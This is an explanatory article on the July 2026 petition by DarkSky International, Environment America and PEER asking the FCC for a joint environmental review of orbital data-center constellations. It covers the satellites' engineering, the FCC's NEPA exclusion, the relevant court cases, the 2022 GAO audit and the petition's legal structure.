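# The 2026 demand for an environmental review of orbital data centers

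## Orbital data centers and the agencies that license them

On July 8, 2026, three American nonprofit groups asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that licenses US commercial satellites, to stop approving data centers in orbit until it had studied their combined environmental effects. Environment America, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility and DarkSky International, which campaigns against light pollution, made the request in a *Petition to Initiate Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement on Orbital Data Center Applications* (2026). The environmental law organization Earthjustice represented them. On September 30 the FCC instead voted to exempt satellite licensing from environmental review, and on November 25 it approved a plan by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, for up to one million data-center satellites.

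### What an orbital data center is

An orbital data center is a satellite, or a fleet of them, that uses solar power to run AI or other computing in space. A constellation is a fleet that one operator runs as a single system. The constellations in this dispute are large because each satellite provides little computing power. SpaceX's first model, the AI1, would carry computers that draw 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak. Musk compared that to one rack of Nvidia servers on the ground, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft*. In August, SpaceX (2026) told investors that it expected to end the year with more than 2 gigawatts of computing on the ground. Matching that in orbit would take nearly 17,000 AI1s, more than the total number of satellites now working.

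The attraction of orbit is electricity. A new data center on the ground needs land, a grid connection and often water. SpaceX argues on its web page *Starmind*, named after its planned constellation, that orbit is the fastest way to grow "given the growing difficulty of finding electrical power sources on Earth." But a satellite in an ordinary low Earth orbit, up to about 2,000 km above the ground, circles the planet in roughly an hour and a half to two hours and can spend a third of each orbit in the Earth's shadow. During that time, its expensive chips would sit idle or run on batteries, which are heavy.

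All four companies that the petitioners name therefore chose sun-synchronous orbits. Such an orbit passes near the poles, and its plane turns about one degree a day, in step with the Earth's movement around the Sun, so it keeps a fixed angle to the Sun all year. The pull of the Earth's equatorial bulge turns the plane without using fuel. If the plane lies along the line between day and night, the satellite crosses the equator at about 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. local time, and its panels stay in almost constant sunlight. SpaceX also asked for orbits tilted only 30 degrees from the equator. Satellites there would pass through the Earth's shadow on most orbits, so some of the satellites in the plan would lack the steady sunlight that SpaceX describes in its publicity.

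Heat is the harder engineering problem. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which moving air or water carries away from a rack on the ground. Space is cold, but a vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite can lose it only by radiating it as infrared light. The AI1 would pump liquid through up to 110 square meters of fold-out radiator panels. The International Space Station's main cooling system sheds about 70 kilowatts through 422 square meters, according to Tom's Hardware. SpaceX's panels would have to shed more than six times as much heat per square meter.

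Hotter panels make this possible in principle. A surface radiates power P = εσAT⁴, where A is its area, T its absolute temperature, σ a physical constant and ε a measure of how close it comes to an ideal radiator, so a moderately warmer panel sheds far more heat. Assuming ε is 0.9 and ignoring the sunlight and earthlight that the panels absorb, they must run at about 48 °C to shed 120 kilowatts if each face measures 110 square meters, or at about 109 °C if 110 square meters is the total for both faces. Liquid-cooled electronics can work at the lower temperature, but the higher one would be too hot for the chips.

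Opinion on cooling is divided, though less sharply than it was. In *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, the research group Forethought calls it "surprisingly manageable" and perhaps even cheaper than on Earth. In *Starmind*, Canales (2026) still counts it among the reasons to expect a pilot fleet at most. He is a satellite-industry analyst who once worked at Viasat, which opposed SpaceX's application. Another difficulty is that nobody can replace a dead chip in orbit. Forethought estimates that operators might need about 38 percent more panels, racks and cooling equipment over five years to compensate.

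The results reach the ground mostly by laser. According to Notebookcheck's *SpaceX lists AI1 satellite cooling specs for Starmind data center in space*, each satellite sends its output by laser through neighboring satellites to Starlink, SpaceX's existing internet constellation, which sends it down to ground stations. Blue Origin would use its planned communications constellation, TeraWave, in the same way. The operator also needs radio to command and track the satellites, and can use it as a backup for the lasers. Even this limited use of radio has large legal consequences, because it gives the FCC its authority over the satellites.

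These links carry much less data than the cables inside a building. Training an AI model requires thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so Forethought expects orbital data centers, at least early on, to run finished models for users rather than train new ones.

Very little of this hardware exists. Kepler Communications operates an orbital data center with 44 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work, according to S&P Global. SpaceX expects to begin launching AI1 satellites in 2027. They are to carry a 72-processor Nvidia computer that takes up a third of the usual space, according to *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth* (Udinmwen, 2026). Canales reviewed four independent models and found that orbital computing costs from 1.5 to more than 3 times as much as the same capacity on the ground. Forethought thinks the gap could close within three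 to five years if Starship, SpaceX's new heavy rocket, stays on schedule.

### The applications

By the time of the July petition, four companies had asked the FCC to approve data-center constellations, all over a span of about three and a half months. Starcloud, a startup founded in 2024, had flown one demonstration satellite. Blue Origin belongs to Amazon founder Jeff Bezos. Cowboy Space, started by a co-founder of the trading app Robinhood, plans its first launch for 2028.

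| Applicant and system | Filed in 2026 | Satellites, up to | Altitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, Starmind | January 30 | 1,000,000 | 500 to 2,000 km |
| Starcloud | February 4 | 88,000 | 600 to 850 km |
| Blue Origin, Project Sunrise | March 19 | 51,600 | 500 to 1,800 km |
| Cowboy Space, Stampede | May 11 | 20,000 | 700 to 1,000 km |

The four requests total 1,159,600 satellites, some 77 times the roughly 15,000 active in orbit in 2026. SpaceX accounts for 86 percent of the total, but the other three requests alone would increase the number of active satellites more than tenfold, and even Cowboy Space's 20,000 is more than the number now active. The requested figures are upper limits, and an applicant loses little by asking for a high one. SpaceX's approved altitude range, 500 to 1,002 km, is also narrower than the one it requested.

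Other plans are at earlier stages. *To ODC or not to ODC* (Shi and Christensen, 2026), written for the Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, listed nine projects in May. Besides the four applicants, the list included Google, which is working with the imaging company Planet on Project Suncatcher. Its reference design has 81 satellites, and a prototype is due around 2027. Axiom Space, Sophia Space and a company named Orbital had announced plans without giving satellite numbers. The largest foreign project on the list, by China's ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab, involves 2,800 satellites, and the others, in China, India and Japan, involve a handful each.

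The petitioners want any review to cover Google's project, if the company applies, and also Reflect Orbital, a startup that would launch mirrors rather than computers, to direct sunlight at places on the ground at night. Reflect Orbital's application is for one test satellite, but it hopes to have 50,000 by 2035. At the end of November, the FCC had approved only SpaceX's data centers, as Smith (2026) reported in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*.

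The satellites' size matters to the environmental argument as much as their number, and SpaceX has published the most about size. It describes the AI1 as 20 meters tall with a wingspan of 70 meters, slightly wider than a Boeing 747-8. The design has been growing. Jin (2026), in *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт* on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the wingspan had passed 75 meters and that Musk said in October each satellite would have solar panels of more than 250 kilowatts, about a fifth more than the space station's. Jin gives about 11 meters for an early Starlink satellite and about 60 for the newest. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) puts the approved satellites at 70 to 75 meters.

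SpaceX's website does not list a mass for the AI1, but it gives a ratio of 70 kilowatts per ton. At the 150-kilowatt peak, that implies a mass of a little over two tons. This estimate is rough because the ratio predates the larger panels and SpaceX told the FCC that it would build different versions of the hardware for different altitudes.

### Replacing a million satellites

Satellites wear out and their chips go out of date, so an operator must keep launching replacements to maintain a constellation at full size. The number needed each year is the size of the fleet divided by the life of a satellite. With a million satellites that each last five years, SpaceX would launch 200,000 and bring down another 200,000 every year. That is about 550 a day in each direction, or one every two to three minutes. Together, the four applicants would launch about 232,000 a year and bring down as many.

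The petitioners assumed that each satellite would last five years, as DarkSky had in a March filing. If the satellites lasted ten years, the rate would halve. The calculation also assumes that every old satellite will re-enter the atmosphere, which SpaceX has not promised. NASA complained to the FCC in March that the application had "minimal details" on how many satellites would re-enter and how many SpaceX would instead raise above 2,000 km. SpaceX also asked to leave some in orbit around the Sun, a request that the FCC deferred, according to Canales. The petitioners therefore write of "as many as" 200,000 re-entries, though the launch figure does not depend on where the old satellites go.

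Replacement alone would require launching 200,000 satellites a year, which at two tons each would weigh 400,000 tons. Musk told investors in August that SpaceX was putting roughly 2,500 tons a year into orbit and the rest of the world around 300, so the replacements would weigh 160 times SpaceX's present total. Musk's stated ambition for Starship is well over a million tons a year, which would be enough.

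Launch permits also limit the size of the fleet. Jin cites estimates of 30 to 50 AI1s per Starship flight, so launching 200,000 satellites a year would take between 4,000 and 6,700 flights. By Canales's count, regulators have approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year across three sites. If all of them carried only AI1s, SpaceX could launch between 4,350 and 7,250 satellites a year and, if each lasted five years, sustain a fleet of 22,000 to 36,000. That is a few percent of the licensed number, though it would still be one of the largest changes ever made to low Earth orbit.

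The figure of 200,000 a year follows from the one million satellites that SpaceX asked the government to approve. It is fair to ask an agency that approves a million satellites what effect they would have. But the figure is not a forecast for the 2020s, and anyone who cites it as evidence that harm is already on its way overstates the case.

### Who decides what

No single US agency approves a data center in space. The FCC licenses the satellites, and Congress has told it to grant an application if doing so serves the "public interest, convenience, and necessity." In practice, its work centers on radio. It assigns frequencies so that operators do not interfere with one another, and it sets deployment deadlines so that operators cannot hold unused frequencies that others want. It also examines each applicant's plan for avoiding debris and disposing of dead satellites.

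The legal term "public interest" covers much more than radio, and both sides rely on it. According to Shi and Christensen, applicants argue that fast approval serves the public interest because it keeps American industry competitive and meets the demand for AI. The petitioners respond that the FCC cannot tell whether a million satellites are in the public interest until it knows how they would affect the sky and the atmosphere.

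The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses the rockets. KeepTrack's *FAA Approves Starship Launches from LC-39A, FCC Accepts Orbital Data Center Filing* records that the agency approved Starship launches from pad LC-39A at Kennedy Space Center early in 2026, at about the time the FCC accepted SpaceX's filing for the satellites. The FAA also licenses re-entries, but only of craft meant to return intact, such as capsules. A satellite that burns up at the end of its life needs no re-entry license from the FAA. The FCC oversees its disposal and checks the risk that surviving fragments will hit someone.

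Other agencies can advise the FCC but cannot block a license. NASA sends the FCC technical comments. In March 2026, the Commerce Department's Office of Space Commerce proposed a voluntary certification scheme for new kinds of space activity. Leaders of the House science committee from both parties wrote to the FCC that its plan to rewrite the licensing rules overstepped its authority over space safety. But by May, Shi and Christensen note, the House had not advanced a bill giving that authority to anyone else.

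The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. It applies to both the FAA and the FCC, but the FCC had long treated satellite licenses as a class of action that normally needs no study.

SpaceX's application shows the route from filing to decision. The company filed on January 30 with a description of the system, a technical attachment and a list of rules that it wanted the FCC to waive. On February 4 the Space Bureau, the staff office that decides satellite applications under powers delegated by the commissioners, accepted it for filing. Acceptance means only that the Bureau will consider an application. The notice, the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), also set the timetable:

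- until March 6, anyone could comment or file a petition to deny, which is a formal objection;
- until March 16, SpaceX could respond;
- until March 23, the objectors could reply.

The FCC received well over a thousand comments. SpaceX answered on the last permitted day with its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026). After the deadlines, companies and campaigners could keep making their case to FCC staff as long as they disclosed these contacts. The Bureau then had to weigh the record and grant the application in full or in part, attach conditions, or refuse it. A losing party can ask the commissioners to review the Bureau's decision and then go to court.

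In March, the National Law Review article *Bringing Order to Orbit* (2026) predicted that reviews would take at least a year and noted that the FCC had usually approved complex systems in stages. But the Bureau decided SpaceX's case in just under ten months and authorized all one million satellites at once.

Each of the four applications has its own file, deadlines and record, and the FCC's ordinary process does not require it to consider them together. The closest procedure is a processing round, in which the FCC compares rival requests for the same frequencies. That procedure covers radio use, not environmental effects, and SpaceX asked the FCC to let it skip the round.

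## How US environmental review works and why satellites were excused from it

NEPA makes agencies disclose what their environmental studies find, but an agency that has properly studied a harmful project may still approve it. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a railroad in Utah, the Supreme Court wrote that "NEPA is a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock." The FCC quoted that line in its 2025 proposal to rewrite its environmental rules, *Modernizing the Commission's National Environmental Policy Act Rules*.

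A full review of data-center satellites would have required the FCC to publish estimates of the harm and compare alternatives, such as a smaller fleet, before deciding whether a license served the public interest. The review could not have forbidden the satellites.

### What counts as a major federal action

NEPA applies only to a "major federal action." A dam that the government builds qualifies, and a private project that needs a federal permit can too. Since 2023, the statute has defined the term as an action that the agency determines is "subject to substantial Federal control and responsibility." The definition excludes private projects with little or no federal money and those in which the agency is too little involved to control the outcome. It also excludes decisions in which the agency has no discretion and actions whose effects lie entirely outside US jurisdiction.

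For decades the FCC presumed "without any analysis" that certain activities were major federal actions and then excluded nearly all of them from study, as it acknowledged in a September draft order, *Modernizing the Commission's National Environmental Policy Act Rules* (2026). The definition of a major federal action made little practical difference to satellites as long as the exclusion covered them.

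### Three levels of study

The lightest treatment is a categorical exclusion. An agency decides in advance that a class of actions normally has no significant environmental effect, so actions in that class don't need an environmental study. The agency must still watch for extraordinary circumstances, meaning features that could make a normally harmless action harmful. An FCC factsheet defines environmental effects to include ecological, aesthetic, historic and social effects, including indirect and cumulative ones. A brighter night sky could therefore count as an environmental effect even if it harmed no plant or animal.

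An environmental assessment is a shorter study, used when no exclusion covers an action and the agency either expects no significant harm or does not know whether the harm would be significant. At the FCC, the applicant writes it. The FCC's *Consideration of environmental assessments (EAs); findings of no significant impact* (2017) requires the applicant to explain the proposal's environmental consequences in enough detail for FCC staff to judge whether they are significant. Staff can ask for more information, and they must reach their own conclusion. If they find no significant impact, they issue a formal finding, the applicant gives local public notice of it, and the application proceeds.

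If staff instead expect a significant impact, the applicant can amend the project to reduce the harm. The FCC prepares an environmental impact statement only if that fails. Its staff write the statement first as a draft and then in final form. NEPA requires it to cover the foreseeable effects, the unavoidable harm, and a reasonable range of alternatives, including doing nothing.

The FCC has never reached this last stage, and its 2026 draft order stated that none of its actions had ever required an impact statement. Its rule on these statements, in the eCFR's *Actions which normally will have a significant impact upon the environment*, lists no type of project that automatically needs one, because the agency found "no common pattern" among the actions it reviewed. The July petition asked the FCC for a programmatic impact statement, which would cover several projects at once.

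### The FCC's exclusion of 1986

In 1986 the FCC adopted a single exclusion for nearly everything it does, although agencies can write a separate one for each type of harmless action. The rule, section 1.1306 of its regulations, covers actions "deemed individually and cumulatively to have no significant effect" on the environment. The word "cumulatively" matters in the present dispute because it means the FCC had presumed that satellite licenses were harmless together as well as individually.

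The FCC based the exclusion on the environmental information it had been collecting from many applicants. It had rarely found a significant impact, so it concluded that telecommunications did not generally raise environmental concerns. But its experience was mainly with equipment on the ground. The FCC was not licensing many satellites in 1986, according to Scientific American's *Satellite Constellations Could Harm the Environment, New Watchdog Report Says*.

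A short list of circumstances overrode the exclusion and required an assessment. The eCFR's *Actions that may have a significant environmental effect*, from the government's online edition of federal regulations, shows the list as it stood in June 2026. It covered facilities that:

- would stand in a designated wilderness area;
- would stand in a designated wildlife preserve;
- might affect threatened or endangered species or their critical habitat;
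- would harm historic places that are on the National Register or eligible for it;
- might affect Indian religious sites;
- would stand in a floodplain, less than a foot above the expected flood level;
- would significantly change the land surface, for example by filling wetlands or clearing forest;
- would put high-intensity white lights on a tower in a residential neighborhood.

An applicant also had to write an assessment if its transmitters would expose people to more radio energy than FCC limits allow. To protect migratory birds, the rules required assessments for many towers more than 450 feet tall.

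These questions suit an applicant who wants to build a tower. None of them mentions orbit, the upper atmosphere or the night sky. The endangered-species item could be read to cover light reflected from satellites, but the FCC relied on applicants to judge first whether any item applied to them. A satellite company could therefore find nothing on the list that described its project and file no assessment.

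Two other provisions could bring an excluded project back into review. Under section 1.1307(c), anyone who believed that the project would have a significant environmental effect could send the responsible FCC bureau a detailed written petition. The bureau had to consider the petition and, if it determined that the project "may have a significant environmental impact," require the applicant to write an assessment. Under section 1.1307(d), the bureau could reach the same conclusion without a petition. DarkSky International, Environment America, and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility invoked section 1.1307(c) in July, citing *American Bird Conservancy v. FCC*, a 2008 decision in which the federal appeals court in Washington confirmed that outsiders could use that provision.

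In its 2026 draft, the FCC explained that an action that "may" have a significant effect is one whose effects are unknown, and that it needs an assessment. On that reading, the threshold is low on paper, because a petitioner does not have to prove harm. But the bureau decides whether an action meets the threshold, and the petitioner has to make its case with whatever the applicant has disclosed about the satellites.

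In practice, few projects required an environmental assessment. The FCC counted 6,452 applications to register towers over six months in 2024 and 2025, of which 51, or 0.79 percent, required one. It cited this as proof that its licensing has little effect on the environment. The figure is reasonable evidence for towers, which the list describes well, but almost no evidence for satellites, because the rules gave nobody a routine reason to study them.

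### How one Starlink application went through the rules

SpaceX applied to operate 29,988 internet satellites in its second-generation Starlink constellation. None of the listed circumstances applied, so the company did not have to write an assessment. The International Dark-Sky Association (now DarkSky International) asked for one anyway, citing a report that predicted significant atmospheric effects from launches and re-entries and light pollution from the satellites in orbit.

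The FCC then had to decide whether the license might have a significant environmental effect. It concluded that the license would not, and in December 2022 approved 7,500 satellites, a quarter of the number requested. Judge Rao (2024), in *International Dark-Sky Association, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, set out the agency's reasoning on each kind of harm.

On atmospheric pollution, the FCC relied on two European Space Agency studies that dealt specifically with re-entering spacecraft. It gave less weight to the association's report because the report emphasized how little scientists knew about emissions from constellations, and because it considered all 29,988 satellites when the FCC was licensing only 7,500.

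The FCC relied on SpaceX's promises to address the satellites' brightness. The company was changing its hardware and software to make the satellites dimmer and was working with NASA and the National Science Foundation. The new satellites would orbit lower than earlier ones, which reduces the sunlight they reflect at night, and astronomers could use SpaceX's tracking data to avoid them. The FCC also attached conditions to the license.

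The FCC relied on the FAA's review of the launches. FCC rules excused an applicant from writing an environmental assessment if another agency had taken responsibility for the environmental question, and the FAA had already studied SpaceX's launches and found no significant impact.

The FCC approved 7,500 satellites without an environmental assessment of the constellation from either SpaceX or its own staff. It considered the environment within the licensing decision, using studies and promises already in the file. An assessment would have required SpaceX to describe the project's consequences in one document, which critics could then have tested.

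The FCC's reasoning is weakest in how it treats uncertainty. If scientists do not understand what satellite constellations emit, that is a reason to think the emissions' significance is unknown. When significance is unknown, NEPA calls for an assessment unless an exclusion applies. Because an exclusion did apply, the FCC could count the same uncertainty against the people asking for a study.

### Two tests in court

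Opponents of a satellite license can appeal to the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit. Before the court considers whether the FCC broke the law, they must show standing, meaning that the decision has injured them or is about to. Under NEPA, the injury must also be environmental. The court applied both requirements in a case about Starlink in August 2022 and did not decide whether the FCC should have required an environmental study.

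That case concerned a 2021 FCC order that let SpaceX move the rest of its first constellation to a lower altitude. Viasat, a competing satellite operator, and an organization called The Balance Group argued that the FCC needed to do an environmental assessment first. Judge Katsas (2022) wrote for a unanimous panel in *Viasat, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* that neither could bring the claim.

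Viasat's best argument was that debris from SpaceX's satellites might hit one of its own. The court found this "much too speculative," because several unlikely things would have to happen in sequence. First, a SpaceX satellite would have to collide with something. The FCC had put the chance of that between 1 in 44 and 1 in 200 over the next century, depending on how many satellites SpaceX launched and how many it failed to dispose of. The collision would then have to produce a fragment large enough to do damage, and by Viasat's account only 0.5 percent of the debris in orbit was that large. Finally, the fragment would have to escape detection and strike the one Viasat satellite that flew near the constellation.

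Viasat also complained that SpaceX's satellites made Viasat's operations more complex and expensive. The court replied that these were economic injuries, which NEPA does not protect against. Viasat argued that crowding in orbit was an environmental problem, like traffic around a new building. The court accepted that people who live with congestion can sue over it, but it did not believe that Viasat or anyone connected with it personally suffered a nuisance from congestion in space. Katsas wrote that someone who wants to see elephants at the Bronx Zoo cannot sue over the treatment of elephants in Sri Lanka.

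The Balance Group failed for lack of evidence. It said it had diverted staff and at least $10,000 to studying SpaceX's system but gave few details of how it spent the money. Two people swore they were members, but the group did not show what role members had in running or funding it.

Much of this reasoning depended on the facts of the case. The collision odds were for a constellation of about 4,400 satellites, and an operator with many satellites near a fleet of a million could present very different odds. But the limit on economic claims applies at any scale, so a company that objects to Starmind mainly as a competitor would face the same obstacle under NEPA.

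When the International Dark-Sky Association appealed the second-generation license, it avoided The Balance Group's mistakes by submitting statements from two members. James Lowenthal, an astronomy professor, described how light pollution harmed his research, teaching and enjoyment of the night sky. Diana Umpierre described the harm from light pollution and from not having an assessment she could use to educate the public. In July 2024, Rao and two other judges held that this was enough for the association to bring its case, because the members "use" the sky, much as hikers use a forest, and the satellites would spoil that use. The association did not have to prove that a study would have changed the outcome, only that the FCC could have changed its mind after seeing one.

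That ruling helps the July petitioners because DarkSky is one of them. It means a group of stargazers can get a court to hear an environmental challenge to a satellite license. The injuries the court accepted all concerned light, but it also considered the association's arguments about the atmosphere.

The association still lost on every argument. The court found that the FCC had answered the report and reasonably explained why it preferred the European studies. It held that an agency may consider an applicant's efforts to reduce harm when judging whether an effect is significant. The association had argued that the need for such efforts was itself evidence of significant harm. The court responded that agencies would have a reason to leave out useful license conditions if those conditions could trigger a study.

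The exception for work done by another agency applied only if that agency had "assumed responsibility" for the environmental question. Finally, the association argued that the FAA had never assumed responsibility for the FCC's satellite license. Rao called this reading "overly literal." The FCC had relied on the FAA only for the effects of launches, which the FAA had studied.

Courts require an agency's decision to be reasonable and reasonably explained, which is a lower standard than being correct. The judges therefore did not find that 7,500 satellites were harmless, and they did not consider whether the FCC should still have used an exclusion written in 1986. Part of the reasoning they upheld would be hard to reuse for Starmind, because the FCC had discounted a warning about 29,988 satellites on the grounds that it was licensing only 7,500, and a license for one million allows more than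 130 times that number.

### The 2022 audit

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the exclusion after a law paper by Ramon Ryan questioned whether the FCC could lawfully exclude satellites from environmental review. According to Scientific American, a congressional staff member gave the paper to Senator Tammy Duckworth, and she and Senator Brian Schatz requested an audit.

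The GAO published *Satellite Licensing* in November 2022, a few weeks before the FCC licensed the second-generation Starlink. The GAO found that the FCC had never reviewed and documented whether its exclusion should apply to large constellations. It noted that the circumstances that overrode the exclusion mostly concerned the Earth's surface. The FCC also had no schedule for reviewing the exclusion and had not published the factors that would make a constellation an extraordinary case.

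FCC officials told the auditors they were always considering whether the exclusion was still appropriate. But they could not produce documents showing they had reviewed it specifically for large constellations, according to E&E News' *GAO urges review of satellites' environmental impacts*.

The GAO criticized the FCC for not documenting its reasoning. It recommended that the agency decide, in writing, whether licensing large constellations is normally harmless, set a schedule for reviewing the exclusion, and publish the factors it would use to identify exceptions. The GAO did not conclude that constellations cause significant harm or that the exclusion was unlawful.

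The FCC agreed with all three recommendations but postponed acting on them. In an FCC (2023) letter to congressional committee leaders, Jessica Rosenworcel, then the agency's chair, wrote that the FCC would keep reviewing applications case by case. She called applying NEPA to activities mainly in outer space a new issue. She expected the FCC to review its rules after the White House Council on Environmental Quality, which oversees NEPA across the government, finished revising its own.

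Waiting was partly reasonable, because the FCC would have had to align its rules with the new regulations anyway. But reviewing applications one at a time could not settle the GAO's question of whether large constellations belong in a class of normally harmless actions. In June and July 2026, FCC officials told the GAO that they were still considering public comments and had no timeline. All three recommendations remained open more than three and a half years after the audit, with applications for over a million satellites pending.

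### How the law changed around the exclusion

While the FCC waited, Congress and the president changed the framework. Congress amended NEPA in June 2023 as part of the Fiscal Responsibility Act, a deal to raise the federal debt limit. The amendments added the definition of a major federal action and wrote into the statute the three levels of study, which had previously rested largely on regulations. They also limited most assessments to one year and 75 pages, and most impact statements to two years and 150 pages.

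The amendments help both sides. The deadlines weaken the argument that a review would delay a new industry indefinitely, though two years is still a long time for a company that plans to begin launching in 2027. The definition lets an agency that wants to avoid a review do so earlier in the process. If the agency determines that it lacks substantial control over a project, NEPA does not apply and the agency does not need an exclusion.

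The council finished revising its regulations in 2024. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked the 1977 order under which the council had issued binding rules. He also told agencies to "prioritize efficiency and certainty over any other objectives" in their environmental procedures. The council withdrew its regulations in an interim rule that February and confirmed the withdrawal in January 2026.

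The council's authority to issue the regulations was already in doubt. In November 2024, two of the three judges on a D.C. Circuit panel concluded in *Marin Audubon Society v. FAA* that the council had never had the power to issue binding rules. The D.C. Circuit (2025) declined to rehear the case, although according to an opinion accompanying that decision, the panel's conclusion was unnecessary to the result.

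The withdrawal left each agency with the statute, its own procedures and nonbinding advice from the council. This was a considerable change for the FCC, which had traditionally borrowed definitions from the council's regulations. The stable national rules that Rosenworcel had been waiting for were no longer coming. The withdrawal also removed part of the legal basis for the Starlink ruling. The judges had cited one of the withdrawn regulations when they allowed the FCC to count SpaceX's efforts to reduce brightness, but they also relied on an earlier decision of their own court, which still stands.

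The Supreme Court's *Seven County* decision then made agencies' choices harder to challenge. The justices told lower courts to give agencies substantial deference on the scope and detail of a review, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *Orbital Data Centers Could Put National Environmental Policy Act to the Test* (2026).

None of these changes removed the FCC's own rules. When the petitioners filed in July 2026, the 1986 exclusion and the provision that let outsiders request an exception were still in force. Both applied to satellites until September 30, when the FCC voted to remove satellite licensing from NEPA review altogether, according to SatNews' *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews* (2026).

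## What the July 2026 petition asks the FCC to do

All three petitioners are advocacy groups. DarkSky International had already taken the FCC to court over Starlink. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) supports government scientists, land managers and enforcement officers who work on environmental protection. Environment America is a network of state environmental groups.

The American Astronomical Society, the main scientific society in the dispute, did not sign the petition, although news reports often called the petitioners "environmental and scientific" groups. Earthjustice's press release, *Coalition Calls for Rigorous Federal Review of Space-Based Data Center Proposals* (2026), used that phrase, as did Space.com's introduction to Gohd (2026), *'Reckless' space-based data centers lack environmental review, drawing criticism*. The IET, a British engineering institution,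 used a version of it. The society filed its own comments on the SpaceX and Blue Origin applications and, according to AAS (2026), on Starcloud's. The petitioners did rely on the society's work, including its simulations of how a million satellites would look from the ground.

### How separate objections became one petition

The petition grew out of comments that the groups filed on individual applications between March and May. DarkSky and PEER both commented on SpaceX's plan on March 6, the deadline for objections. Whitehouse, Fitzgerald and Bear (2026) wrote PEER's comment, *NEPA and SpaceX Orbital Data Centers*. Dinah Bear had been general counsel of the White House Council on Environmental Quality. According to PEER's *FCC Must Consider Impacts of Million-Satellite Constellation* (2026), the three wanted a formal review of SpaceX's constellation that would consider alternatives and be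 open to public comment.

SpaceX answered on March 16. It dismissed environmental concerns as "baseless fearmongering," according to a reply from another objector, the Center for Space Environmentalism (2026). Tech Newsday's *SpaceX proposes phased rollout for 1M-satellite data centre network* reports that SpaceX also urged the FCC to reject a full review because of the delay. The company offered instead to deploy the satellites in phases and monitor their effects on the atmosphere. PEER complained that SpaceX had not yet developed the techniques it promised to use to dim the satellites.

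DarkSky made similar objections to Blue Origin's application in April and Starcloud's in May. By the petitioners' count, Cowboy Space's application contained two sentences on protecting astronomy and Blue Origin's contained three, while SpaceX's referred once to "industry-leading brightness mitigations" without describing any. NASA told the FCC that Blue Origin had submitted no plan for limiting debris and that Starcloud had not provided enough information to calculate the risk of collisions.

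Amazon also petitioned the FCC to deny SpaceX's application. SpaceX then added a copy of Amazon's petition to Blue Origin's file and asked the FCC to apply the same arguments there. SpaceX wanted its competitor to be treated equally, but its request helps the July 2026 petitioners because it implies that the two constellations are similar enough to raise the same questions.

### One review and a pause in licensing

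In July, DarkSky International, Environment America, and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility asked the FCC to write one programmatic environmental impact statement on data-center satellites and to license no such satellites until it was finished. The statement would cover the four pending applications and any similar ones that followed. It would examine whether demand for computing justified so many satellites and what harm they might do. It would also take into account the effects of foreign constellations.

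A programmatic review studies the common effects of a group of projects once, so that later reviews can concentrate on what is particular to each project. One of the petitioners' examples is a 2024 study by the Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the federal land in the American West. The bureau examined a framework for building large solar plants across eleven western states. A later study of one plant can rely on that analysis and deal mainly with the plant's own site.

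The FCC could review orbital data centers in the same way. For example, it would study once how the atmosphere responds to large numbers of satellites burning up, then ask each applicant how many satellites it would launch, how heavy they would be and how long they would last. Without a joint study, the FCC might find each constellation's contribution tolerable without ever considering whether their combined effect was acceptable.

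The pause would have burdened the companies more than any other part of the request. If the FCC had started the study immediately and taken the full two years that NEPA allows, it would have finished in mid-2028. The petitioners argued that a shared study would speed up the review of individual licenses, but this would mainly help later applicants. SpaceX, which had applied first, would wait longest for a decision. The FCC later licensed SpaceX without a pause or a review, according to Common Dreams' *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval of SpaceX's 1 Million Data Center* (2026).

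### Three legal forms in one document

The petitioners told the FCC to treat their document as three kinds of request at once, each of which gave them different rights.

The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, lets people petition an agency to issue, change or repeal a rule. The agency must respond within a "reasonable time," and a petitioner can sue if it takes too long. The petitioners wanted a study rather than a rule, so this kind of petition did not fit their request perfectly, but it was useful because the FCC had to answer it.

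Section 1.1307(c) allows an environmental review despite the 1986 exclusion, and under it the petitioners had to persuade the FCC only that the satellites "may" have a significant effect. They also argued that light and air pollution would reach places and species on the FCC's list of exceptional circumstances. That argument works for endangered species and religious sites, because the list covers facilities that affect them from any location, but not for wilderness areas and wildlife preserves, because the list covers only facilities inside them.

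Finally, the petitioners asked the FCC to treat the document as a petition to deny each application until the agency had complied with NEPA. Filing a petition to deny helps an objector appeal if the FCC grants the license. But the petitioners missed the deadline in SpaceX's case by four months, so the FCC had a reason to dismiss this part of the request without considering its merits.

A lawyer would file all three because the FCC might be able to avoid acting on any one of them. It could reject the Administrative Procedure Act petition for not proposing a rule, or the petition to deny for being late. It could also take satellites out of NEPA altogether, as it had proposed in 2025, which would leave section 1.1307(c) with nothing to apply to. The petitioners also asked the FCC to put their document in the official record of every application. Judges normally review an agency's decision on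 the record the agency had before it, so evidence left out is hard to use later.

Jan Hasselman, one of the two Earthjustice lawyers who signed the petition, said in the group's release, "If we have to sue so that they comply, we will."

### Whether the law requires a joint review

Congress clearly allows the kind of review the petitioners wanted. The 2023 amendments to NEPA define a programmatic document as one that analyzes "a policy, program, plan, or group of related actions," and four similar license applications could be such a group. However, the amendments specify what an agency may do after it has prepared a programmatic document, not when it must prepare one.

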